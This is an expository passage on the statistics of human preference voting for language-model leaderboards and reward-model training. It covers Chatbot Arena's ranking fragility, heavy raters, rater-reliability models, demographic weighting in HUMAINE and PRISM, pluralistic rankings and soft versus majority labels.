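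That swap was well within the published uncertainty. The two models had almost equal scores and intervals several points wide, so they shared first place under the interval-based rule, and removing the two votes didn't change that. Changing the group in first place required removing 29 votes, which added another model to the group. This is a much weaker result than a new model clearly beating the old leader.

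Removing votes at random had much less effect than removing the most influential ones. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the top model never changed. Confidence intervals describe this kind of random variation, while a search for influential votes is meant to find the worst case. Upsets are also normal in honest voting, so deleting only one model's upsets gives it an unfair advantage.

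MT-bench was the most stable of these datasets, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions may be the reason. It also compares only six models, so its top scores may be further apart. On Chatbot Arena, the leader was harder to change when the next model was further behind. Changing the leader took 2 votes in the full dataset, 38 after the researchers removed every battle involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they removed the models in second to fifth place.

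Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model's whole interval had to end up above the other model's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order of the scores. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place in the Chatbot Arena data, the number of removed votes rose from 2 to 19. For those in 12th and 13th place on WebDev Arena, it rose from 3 to 342.

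How many votes researchers remove to change a leaderboard's top model depends on how they search for those votes and fit the scores. On WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed 179 votes, while Huang and colleagues needed only 18. For a given fitting method, each count is an upper limit on the smallest number that would work, and a search that finds no such votes doesn't prove that the ranking is stable.

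## When a few raters supply many of the votes

A leaderboard that counts every vote equally gives one person with 50 votes as much influence as 50 people with one vote each. Weights for rarely sampled pairs don't change this. If heavy voters have different tastes from everyone else, giving each person equal weight instead can reverse the result.

Suppose 100 people compare long answers with short ones. Ten of them cast 50 votes each and prefer the long answer 80% of the time. The other ninety cast one vote each, and 30% of them prefer the long answer. Long answers then win 427 of the 590 votes, or 72%. If we instead average each person's share of votes for long answers, the result is 35%. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn to favor long answers, although most of the raters prefer short ones.

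The gap between the two totals is

pooled share − average per person = Cov(m, p) / m̄

where m is a rater's number of votes, p is that rater's share of votes for the long answer, and m̄ is the average number of votes per rater. In the example the covariance is 2.2 and m̄ is 5.9, which gives the gap of 37 points. Unequal activity alone therefore doesn't separate the totals. They differ only if people who vote more also tend to vote differently.

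Weighting every rating equally sometimes gives nearly the same result as weighting every rater equally. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied 44 cases in which someone rated an identical AI response more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases into four types and averaged the gaps in two ways, weighting either cases or raters equally. The averages differed by less than one point within each type, and by 1.8 points (35.0 against 33.2) across all 44 cases. These averages measure inconsistency rather than preference, and 44 cases is a small sample.

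The per-vote total suits questions about product use. If people vote in proportion to how much they use the product, 72% estimates how often a user would prefer the long answer. The per-person average is better for estimating how many people hold a preference, such as how many subscribers would like longer answers by default. In a paid annotation project, the number of votes mostly reflects how long each annotator worked, so there is little reason to give more weight to annotators who voted more. Even the per-person average describes only the raters, and matching them to a wider population requires census weights.

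In an early public dataset from Chatbot Arena, only 115 of 13,383 users had taken part in at least 25 battles. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of these 115 users, who had entered 59 different prompts on average and 380 at most. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04. Gârbacea and colleagues interpret this as a large difference in taste, but Elo ratings computed from the same votes gave a correlation of 0.43. With about 59 battles spread over 20 models, each model appeared roughly six times per user, so even someone with typical tastes would get a very noisy ranking. The comparison also doesn't show whether heavy voters as a group differ from light ones.

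### What repeated votes are worth

How much information repeated votes add depends on how similar one person's votes are. Let v be the variance of a single vote and r the correlation between two votes by the same rater. The sum of one rater's m votes has variance m × v from the individual votes, plus m(m − 1) × r × v from the correlations between them. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that rater's average:

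(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the votes were independent, the variance would be v/m, so the correlation divides the effective sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r. If 500 users cast 20 votes each and r is 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, and their 10,000 votes are equivalent to about 3,450 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignores the correlation would be too narrow by a factor of 1.7.

Even a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a fairly wide range of tastes. When votes split about evenly overall, individual raters' long-run shares have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

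One rater's votes are never worth more than 1/r independent votes, which is 10 in this example, no matter how many the rater casts. If the 500 users each cast 40 votes instead of 20, the effective sample would grow only from 3,450 to 4,080, whereas recruiting another 500 users with 20 votes each would increase it to 6,900. If r were 0.1 and everyone contributed equally, the 338,704 conversations from 143 people in the HH dataset would be worth about 1,400 independent ones for estimating a preference that applies to all the conversations, such as a taste for longer answers.

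When raters cast different numbers of votes, the m in the formula becomes Σm²/Σm. This is the average number of votes per rater when we pick raters by drawing votes at random, so heavy raters count for more than they do in the plain average. In the example of long and short answers, the plain average is 5.9 votes, but Σm²/Σm is 42.5. With r at 0.1, the 590 votes count as about 115 independent votes, whereas the plain average would give almost 400.

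The same formula gives a compromise between counting votes and counting people. To minimize noise, an analyst can give each rater a total weight of m / [1 + (m − 1)r], which is 1 for a light rater and about 8.5 for someone with 50 votes. The estimated preference for long answers is then 54%. This weighting makes sense if how much raters vote is unrelated to what they prefer, since all three methods then estimate the same quantity. Here the two are related, so 54% is neither the share of votes nor the average across people.

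### Comparisons and resampling by rater

The formula applies directly to comparisons when a rater votes repeatedly on the same pair of models, with m as the rater's number of votes on that pair. On a leaderboard with 400 models, someone who casts 20 votes will rarely see the same pair twice. Their votes can still be correlated if they have a habit that applies to many pairs, such as choosing the longer answer.

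But correlation between votes doesn't always add noise to a score difference. Someone who dislikes X will vote against it in battles with both Y and Z. This lowers X's score but has little effect on the gap between Y and Z, so applying the formula to that gap would overstate the noise.

Robust standard errors can account for both cases if the analyst groups votes by rater. For each vote, the surprise is the result (1 or 0) minus the predicted chance of winning. The ordinary method squares each surprise and adds the squares, while the grouped method adds up each rater's surprises for each model before squaring the totals. Ten surprises of +0.5 from one rater for the same model add 2.5 under the ordinary method and 25 under the grouped one. If five were −0.5 instead, the grouped total would be 0. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method for AI judges, grouping judgments by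 prompt. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true win probability 94.4% to 95.2% of the time.

The bootstrap can do the same if the analyst draws raters instead of individual votes, includes all of each chosen rater's votes, and then refits the scores. In the example, resampling raters instead of votes leaves the estimated share at 72% but raises its standard error from 1.8 points to about 2.7, because the number of heavy raters varies from one sample to the next.

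Both methods need many raters and become unreliable if a handful of people supply most of the votes. They also require a record of who cast each vote. The Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used doesn't identify voters, so outsiders can't calculate per-person totals or resample by person. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) resampled battles from the French arena Compar:IA in *What Wins a Vote?* and acknowledged that their intervals can't account for repeat users.

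### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Grouping by rater corrects the uncertainty but still gives careful and careless votes the same weight. Other methods estimate each rater's reliability and give reliable raters more weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the original version in 1979, for medical records in which several clinicians classify the same patient and nobody knows the correct answer. Each clinician has unknown error rates, such as the chance of recording a healthy patient as ill. The procedure, an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each clinician's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

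When two answers are equally likely and the error rate is the same for both, a rater who is right with probability a gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). The weight is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters who all choose the other answer.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, apply a similar idea to Bradley-Terry scores. In their model, first released in October 2025, rater r makes a real judgment with probability q_r and otherwise flips a coin:

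P(r prefers i to j) = q_r × P(i beats j) + (1 − q_r)/2

The EM algorithm calculates the probability that each vote was a real judgment rather than a coin flip. Suppose a rater's q is currently 0.8. A vote for a 90% favorite is a real judgment with probability 0.88, and a vote for the underdog with probability 0.44. A vote between evenly matched items leaves the probability at 0.8, because a careful rater and a coin-flipper would each choose either item half the time. The rater's new q is the average of these probabilities, pulled toward a beta prior.

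Aczel and colleagues tested the method on human comparisons of chatbots and of image-compression systems. They resampled the raters up to 10,000 times per dataset and counted how often each method put the reference winner first. The table compares their method with a Bradley-Terry fit that has a prior but treats all raters alike, and with Crowd-BT, an earlier method that also estimates reliability. In IHQ, a comparison of 28 image-compression models, the screened raters had passed checks of their eyesight and displays.

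| Dataset | Bradley-Terry with a prior | Crowd-BT | Aczel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHQ, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| IHQ, all raters | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| IHQ, screened raters | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| ConHa (images) | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| HUMAINE (chatbots) | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |

On three other datasets, the ordinary fit found the winner every time. The rest of the ranking barely changed. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when their order is identical, was never more than 0.023 higher than with the ordinary fit, and it was slightly lower on two datasets. Each percentage also measures how often a fit found the winner in resamples of a single dataset, so the large gains come from a few close contests for first place.

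Aczel and Theis disclosed that they worked at Mabyduck and that Mabyduck paid for the IHQ study, where the method gained most. Mabyduck sells ranking and rater-quality evaluation based on Bradley-Terry models.

### Raters with three votes

Reliability is hard to estimate for people who vote only a few times. Suppose someone votes on three matchups in which a careful rater would choose the favorite 80% of the time. A careful rater would choose two favorites and one underdog 38% of the time, and so would a coin-flipper. Three favorites in a row is only about four times as likely from a careful rater as from a coin-flipper. If we had 30 such votes from each person and called everyone who chose at least 20 favorites careful, we would misjudge only about 3% of careful raters and 5% of coin-flippers.

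The beta prior prevents a rater's three votes from producing an extreme reliability estimate, but it does so by keeping the estimate close to the prior's average. In the IHQ data, the method by Aczel and colleagues had little advantage over the ordinary fit when there were few raters or few votes per rater. Crowd-BT did worse than the ordinary fit on HUMAINE and sometimes failed to converge with only one or two raters.

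Asking people to rate some items twice measures consistency more directly, but it takes many ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per person, or 5% to 8% of that person's work, so each person would have to give roughly 190 to 400 ratings. Arena averaged 2.7 votes per person in January 2024.

### When a minority taste looks like error

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each patient has a correct diagnosis, but preferences may have no correct answer. A reliability model can then treat disagreement with the majority as carelessness. Suppose 80 raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, and 20 raters prefer B to A 90% of the time. With equal weights, A wins 74% of votes. In the model by Aczel and colleagues, a rater can be no worse than a coin-flipper, so the 20 dissenters would get a q near 0. If the other 80 kept full weight, A's share would rise to 90% because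 the minority's consistent preference would be discarded as noise.

In the IHQ data, raters who agreed more with the final ranking tended to have higher estimated quality (a correlation of 0.72 among 62 unscreened raters). Some of those raters disagreed with the majority more than half the time, and Aczel and colleagues consider it a success that the model gave them little influence. That seems reasonable for image compression, where raters judge visual quality, but much less so for answers to political or personal questions.

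A rater with a consistent habit can look unreliable. For example, Liu and colleagues studied AI judges that favor whichever answer appears first. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If one answer is better by enough that an unbiased judge would choose it 73% of the time, this judge will choose it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. Even if each answer comes first equally often, the judge picks the better one only 60% of the time overall, so it seems much less sensitive to quality than it is. For small differences in quality, the estimated sensitivity is too low by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. In this example D is 0.8, so the estimate would be about 36% of the true value.

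On three of four datasets, adding a position term for each judge changed which three judges had the lowest estimated sensitivity. On MT-bench, it moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, matching the human ranking. But an analyst can only add a term for a habit they know about, and a minority taste may not correspond to anything as easy to record as the order of the answers.

Repeated items help distinguish minority tastes from carelessness, because a person with unusual tastes should give similar answers both times. But removing inconsistent raters can change whose views count. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They measured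 inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, relative to that person's ratings overall, so the measure could also penalize someone who carefully distinguished mild prompts from severe ones. Consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no clear division between good and bad raters.

### Arbitrary votes and Arena's filters

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how careless voting could affect Chatbot Arena. They replaced some of the votes in a public dataset of about 55,000 with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th of 64, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. The test shows that ranks in the middle of the table were fragile. The researchers say they had no way to estimate how many real votes were careless.

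Zhao and colleagues also asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. Agreement was low, with Fleiss' kappa between −0.12 and 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A filter that removes people who disagree with others would therefore remove some careful voters. The researchers argue that these disagreements aren't noise, since a split vote can show that two models are about equally good. They suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models instead, but this requires many votes per user.

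Arena already limited daily votes from each IP address and compared users' voting patterns with past ones. Zhao and colleagues still got 100 automated votes past its bot checks. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the data.

On 14 July 2025, LMArena announced a stricter limit on repeated prompts. It now caps the number of votes it keeps on each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. On 17 September, it began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns," to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. In the announcement, LMArena didn't explain how the filter identifies these users or how many votes it removes. In January 2026, LMArena said it had applied its vote filters more consistently, with minimal changes to the rankings.

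These filters target repetition and unusual behavior, so someone who casts hundreds of ordinary-looking votes on different prompts can still have hundreds of times the influence of a one-time visitor. Extra votes from the same people make Arena's leaderboard only somewhat more reliable and no more representative, although Arena tells visitors that the leaderboard becomes more "reliable and representative" the more they vote.

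## Correcting for a rater pool that does not match the population

Post-stratification corrects for a rater pool that doesn't match the target population, provided the analyst knows each rater's group and each group's share of that population. The analyst calculates the result within each group, then averages the groups by their population shares:

weighted share = Σ_g W_g × p_g

Here W_g is group g's share of the population, and p_g is the share of the group's votes that favor the model.

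Suppose younger raters cast 800 of 1,000 votes and choose model X over model Y 60% of the time. Older raters cast the other 200 votes and choose X 30% of the time. X wins 54% of all votes. If the population is half younger and half older, X's weighted share is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30%, or 45%, so Y wins. This weighting counts each younger rater's vote as 0.625 votes and each older rater's vote as 2.5, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 640.

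The winner depends on the target population. In this example, Y wins whenever older people make up more than a third of it. A government choosing a chatbot for all its citizens would use census shares. A company that wants to please its current users would use the age shares of those users, and if 80% of them are younger, the raw 54% is already correct. Weights based on AI users need regular updates because the mix of users changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes consumer use spreading across age groups in a single quarter.

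### When a group has only ten votes

Now suppose older raters cast only 10 of the 1,000 votes, and 3 of the 10 favor X. The weighted share is still 45%, but each older rater's vote now moves it by 5 percentage points. With 4 votes for X, the models would tie, and with 5, X would win. If the true share among older people is 30%, five or more of the ten will choose X about 15% of the time. The standard error of the weighted share is 7.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the raw share, and the effective sample size is about 40.

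Partial pooling makes the result more stable by shrinking each group's share toward the overall share. If group shares typically differ from the overall share by about 16 points, the prior has the same weight as about ten votes. The older group's estimate is then about 45%, halfway between its own 30% and the overall 59.7%. This makes X's weighted share 52.4%, and an extra older vote for X would move it by only 2.5 points. With 200 older votes, as in the first example, the prior would have little effect, and the weighted share would be 45.5%.

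Pooling has changed the winner back to X, which is wrong if older people choose X only 30% of the time. But the posterior standard deviation is about 5.6 points, so ten votes are too few to determine which model the population prefers, and doing so requires more older raters.

Rankings of many models need even more data per group. In the language rankings by Moondra and colleagues, a group qualified with only 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. Partial pooling would discount a result like this if few votes supported it.

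### HUMAINE

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, combine partial pooling with census weights. Their leaderboard, HUMAINE, ranks 28 models using judgments from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online studies. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each to two anonymous models at once. The participant then picked a winner or a tie on five questions, one about overall preference and four about narrower qualities such as communication style. The dataset has 119,890 of these judgments, which implies about 24,000 conversations, or roughly one per person.

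The researchers divided participants into 22 overlapping strata: six by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Keeping the strata similar in size gives small groups enough votes, and the census weights later restore each group's actual share of the population.

Ties need their own term in the model. On Arena they are common: Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, counts 17% ties in a sample of English battles, plus 15% in which the voter called both answers bad. HUMAINE uses the Bradley-Terry-Davidson formula, which gives three probabilities:

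P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν. Here η is A's advantage over B, and ν controls how common ties are. If ν is 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, except that one unit of η equals two units of the usual score difference, or 347 points. Two equally good models tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and ties become less likely as the gap between the models grows.

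Simpler ways of handling ties can give very different scores. If A wins 30 of 100 comparisons, B wins 10 and 60 are ties, dropping the ties puts A 191 points ahead. Counting each tie as half a win for both models puts A only 70 points ahead. Fitted to this pair alone, the Davidson formula also gives 191 points, because ν can take whatever value fits the ties. But HUMAINE uses one ν per question for all pairs of models. If other pairs rarely tie, 60 ties are evidence that A and B are close, and the estimated gap shrinks.

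The advantage η also depends on who is rating:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (Δ_A − Δ_B)/√3

Each θ is a model's baseline score. Δ_A is the sum of three adjustments to A's score, one each for the rater's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. Dividing by √3 keeps their sum on the same scale as a single adjustment.

The group adjustments use partial pooling with a scale, τ, estimated from the votes. Each combination of question and group type has its own τ, shared by all 28 models. If age groups mostly agree, the τ for age is close to zero, which pulls every age adjustment toward zero. If they often disagree, τ is larger and the adjustments follow each group's votes more closely. The prior on τ has a mean of 1/12, equivalent to a typical adjustment of about 17 points, so the estimates show large group differences only if the votes support them.

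Finally, Petrova and colleagues average each model's adjustments, weighted by census shares, and add the result to its baseline score. Because the adjustments add up, the method needs only the population share of each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. Estimating every combination separately would split participants into 96 groups, averaging 244 people each and far fewer in the rarest. Averaging scores isn't quite the same as averaging votes, but the difference is usually small. In the opening example, averaging the two groups' log-odds would give X 44.5% instead of 45%.

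Age made the largest difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

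Some of these shifts are noise, because many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But the strata were similar in size, so noise probably doesn't explain why age moved the ranks about twice as much as ethnicity did. Older participants also chose "tie" more often (12.5% of comparisons, versus 9.7% for the youngest group), so dropping ties would slightly reduce older participants' influence.

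The additive formula can miss disagreements that depend on a combination of traits. Suppose young Democrats and older Republicans like a model, while older Democrats and young Republicans dislike it just as much. If the four groups are equal in size, every age and political adjustment is zero, and the disagreement disappears from the results.

HUMAINE also covers only two countries and doesn't adjust for gender, education or income. Its participants earned £9 an hour and chose topics for a study, so their conversations may differ from ordinary use. An AI classifier labeled 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance. All three authors work at Prolific, which stands to gain if developers decide they need demographically balanced panels, though they have published their data for others to check.

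### Who votes on Arena

Much less is known about Arena's voters. LMArena has said that anyone can take part and that "rotating users" help reduce bias, but new voters from the same communities wouldn't make the pool more representative. Caoui describes the voters as researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters.

Outsiders can't confirm that description from the public data. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 votes with the conversations, session identifiers and task categories, but the fields it lists don't include age, country or occupation. Outsiders therefore can't weight these votes by demographic group.

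Analysts can weight battles by task. In Caoui's sample of English Arena battles, 21% were about math or coding, compared with 12% of ChatGPT conversations in 2024 and 5.1% in 2025. Caoui reweights the prompts to match ChatGPT use when estimating how much consumers benefit from better models. Weighting can also change which model wins. A model that wins 60% of math and coding battles and 48% of the rest would win 50.5% overall with Arena's mix of tasks, but only 48.6% with ChatGPT's 2025 mix. Task weights don't change who votes, though, so programmers' opinions of recipes are still used to represent everyone else's.

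### Evidence from PRISM

The choice of raters can change a ranking. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and had them talk with 21 models in late 2023. Participants rated up to four responses to their opening message from 1 to 100. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa.

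These regional shifts probably include a lot of noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models overlapped heavily. Topic also mattered. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena data analyzed in the same way, but the two datasets differed in both topics and participants, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

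The researchers also tested what happens when a small panel chooses one model for everyone. They drew panels from a sample designed to represent the US population, and each panel picked the model it rated highest on average. Panels of 10 or 20 people chose poorly more often than panels of 100. All-male panels of 100 tended to choose worse models for the full sample than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels did slightly better than representative ones for the full sample but worse for its non-white members, a loss hidden by the full-sample average.

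No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model, when shown with three others, had only a 45% probability of being a US participant's top choice, compared with 25% by chance. PRISM's own participants were English-speaking online workers who were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### Self-selection within groups

Weighting by age assumes that older raters are typical of older people in general, which may not be true. Suppose 30% of all older people prefer X, but the older raters are mostly retired engineers, 55% of whom prefer it. If younger raters are typical of their group and again cast 80% of the votes, the raw share for X is 59%. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers it only to 57.5%, while the true population figure is 45%.

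Adding occupation to the weights could help, but only if the analyst knows each rater's occupation and has enough older raters from other fields. Epoch AI, a research organization, similarly warns that people who don't respond to its weighted survey of AI use may differ in ways the weights don't capture. Paid panels have the same problem, because people who sign up for online studies may be unlike others of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

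### Same totals, different levels of satisfaction

Even a perfectly representative sample may not reveal whether a ranking serves most people well. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two imaginary populations ranking six models, a to f. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second population has ten equal groups with ten different rankings. For every pair of models, 60% of each population prefers the alphabetically earlier one, so Bradley-Terry gives both populations the same ranking, with a first and f last.

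Suppose everyone tries the top three models, a, b and c. In the first population, 40% of people prefer all three of the excluded models to any of the top three. In the second, everyone's favorite is among the top three. Both populations have the same pairwise totals, so no weighting of those totals can distinguish them.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A top-k list meets it if, for every excluded model, at most 1/k of people prefer that model to everything on the list. The idea is that a group making up more than 1/k of the population should be able to claim one of the k places. For a top three, the limit is one third, so the list a, b, c passes in the second population but fails in the first, where 40% prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f makes the list meet the standard. A ranking is locally stable if its top-k list meets the standard for every k.

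Checking this requires several votes from the same person, because single votes from different people can't show whether the same people prefer f to a, to b and to c. The proposed method needs roughly k comparisons per person, times a logarithmic factor, and chooses each new pair partly based on that person's earlier answers. It also assumes that people always answer consistently. Caoui counted only about 1.2 battles per session in Arena's public data from 2025, which don't identify voters.

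The mathematical guarantee is also weak for short lists. For a single list of k models, it limits the share of people who prefer an excluded model to about 16/k, which has no effect unless k exceeds 16. For a complete ranking, the best guaranteed limit is about 64/k.

The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues used Arena data to create artificial voters whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 prompt categories. When the clusters were tight, Bradley-Terry's top four and top five both broke the 1/k limit, while two versions of the new method met it at every list length. However, the simulation assumes that each voter's tastes resemble the ranking for a single prompt category, so it shows how Arena's ranking could leave out a large group but isn't evidence that the real ranking does.

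### Estimating group sizes from pairwise votes

A single language model can serve different groups by varying its answers, much as a leaderboard can by listing several models. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose population-proportional alignment in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. This method aims to give each response a probability close to the share of people who like it best. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, the language model should give the first about 60% of the time and the second about 40%, whereas standard reward maximization would always give the first.

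With more than two options, pairwise votes don't reveal how many people favor each one. In the first imaginary population above, f is the favorite of 40% of people, and in the second it is nobody's favorite. But the votes do set an upper limit. People who like a response best will choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate against any other response. Kim and colleagues call this limit u_i and set each response's probability to

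u_i / Σ_j u_j

The table applies this rule to the six options in the example.

| Option | Favorite of, first population | Favorite of, second population | Upper limit | Probability, β = 0 | Probability, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 50% | 60% | 23% | 69% |
| b | 0% | 30% | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| c | 0% | 20% | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| d | 0% | 0% | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| e | 0% | 0% | 40% | 15% | 6% |
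| f | 40% | 0% | 40% | 15% | 6% |

The limits add up to 2.6, which guarantees every group's favorite at least 1/2.6, or 38%, of its proportional share. However, d and e each get 15% although they are nobody's favorite in either population. The method also considers only first choices, so it ignores whether people find the other answers acceptable or terrible.

In both populations, a majority prefers a to every other option, so a majority rule would always select a and give f's supporters nothing. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always select such a majority winner and also guarantee every group some fraction of its proportional share. They let developers choose a compromise by multiplying each u_i by exp(β × u_i) before converting the values to probabilities. A β of 0 gives the proportional rule, and a larger β concentrates probability on the options with the highest limits, as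 the last column shows.

The researchers measured this trade-off using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. As β increased, the chance that a person preferred the selected movie to a random one rose from 60% to 78%, while the percentage of its proportional share that the worst-off group received fell from 49% to zero. Standard reward maximization also scored 78% on the first measure and zero on the second.

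Results for language models were less clear. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and compared their method with direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In an artificial test about favorite colors, the proportional version won 62% of comparisons with the original model, against 86% for direct preference optimization. But the worst-served group received 9% of its proportional share, compared with zero under direct preference optimization. On a dataset of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences instead of people, win rates differed by less than one percentage point. The measured gain in proportionality was small when the groups differed in the expertise they wanted, but larger when they differed in preferred style.

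These methods treat the raters as if they were the whole population. If 80% of the raters are younger, proportional alignment will carry that imbalance into the language model's answers. A developer who knows the raters' ages could first weight the comparisons to match the intended users, then calculate the limits from the weighted win rates.

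## Training reward models on labels with different numbers of votes

A reward model learns from pairs of responses, and some pairs have more votes than others. In the *PrivacyAlign* (2026) training data, from a project on how AI agents handle private information, two to six people judged each pair, 2.47 on average. A developer with data like these must decide how much a six-vote pair should count and what the reward model should learn when the six people disagree.

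Suppose k of n raters prefer response A to response B. Let d be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and let σ(d) be the Bradley-Terry chance that A wins a vote. Training adjusts the reward model to make a total loss as small as possible. If every vote is a separate training example, the pair adds this much to the loss:

−k × ln σ(d) − (n − k) × ln σ(−d)

Dividing the loss summed over a pair's n votes by n gives the pair's average loss, whose training target is the soft label k/n, the share of raters who preferred A. With a majority label, the loss is −ln σ(d) if most raters preferred A and −ln σ(−d) if most preferred B, regardless of the margin. A developer can also train only on pairs where raters agree.

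If every pair has just one vote, as is common, all four choices give the same loss. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps one of MultiPref's four votes on each pair to imitate typical RLHF data, then tests the reward model against majority labels.

With more votes, the choices diverge. The slope of the loss measures how strongly a pair pushes the model to raise A's score relative to B's. The table gives this push at the start of training, when the two scores are equal. The last column is for the method that drops every pair that isn't unanimous.

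| Votes for A | Sum over votes | Average per pair | Majority label | Drop disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 15 of 22 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 22 of 22 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the loss is summed over votes, a unanimous pair with 22 votes counts 22 times as much as a pair with one vote. Summing is the maximum likelihood choice, and it makes the best use of the data if votes are independent and the reward model can represent people's true preferences on every pair. But all 22 votes concern the same two texts, so they provide less information about other prompts than 22 votes on different pairs would. Difficult cases would also dominate training if a developer requested extra votes on them.

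Averaging counts every pair equally, so the pair with one vote affects training almost three times as much as the pair with 15 of 22, although it is much weaker evidence. A compromise is to weight each pair's average by n / [1 + (n − 1)r], the formula used earlier for heavy raters, where r is now the correlation between votes on the same pair that remains after accounting for the reward model's scores. If r is 0.1, a pair with 22 votes counts about 7 times as much as a pair with one.

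The summed and averaged losses are both lowest when the predicted vote share equals the observed one. For 15 of 22 votes, that is a score gap of ln(15/7), or about 0.76. Training on the majority label instead keeps increasing the gap without limit.

### Disagreement as error or as taste

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. A single vote favors B 40% of the time, a majority of five votes favors B 32% of the time, and a majority of many votes almost always favors A. A reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs learns roughly the average of their labels, so the gap it learns between the scores of A and B depends on how many votes each pair received.

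| Votes per pair | Majority label favors B | Score gap from majority labels | Score gap from soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 15% | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| 101 | 2% | 3.9 | 0.41 |

A majority label is useful when 40% of raters choose response B because they missed a mistake in it, since the label removes their errors. But if 40% simply like B better, the majority label erases their preference, and collecting more votes erases it more completely. Uneven vote counts also make the same 60–40 preference look weak on pairs with one vote and overwhelming on pairs with a hundred.

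Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right label depends on the raters' role. If raters stand in for the developer's own judgment or help establish a fact, disagreement is mostly error and a single label is usually enough. If they provide evidence of what a community prefers, the developer wants to know how they split, so the label should be the share of votes. If they have authority to decide on the public's behalf, votes alone can't settle which label is fair, although majority rule is the usual default.

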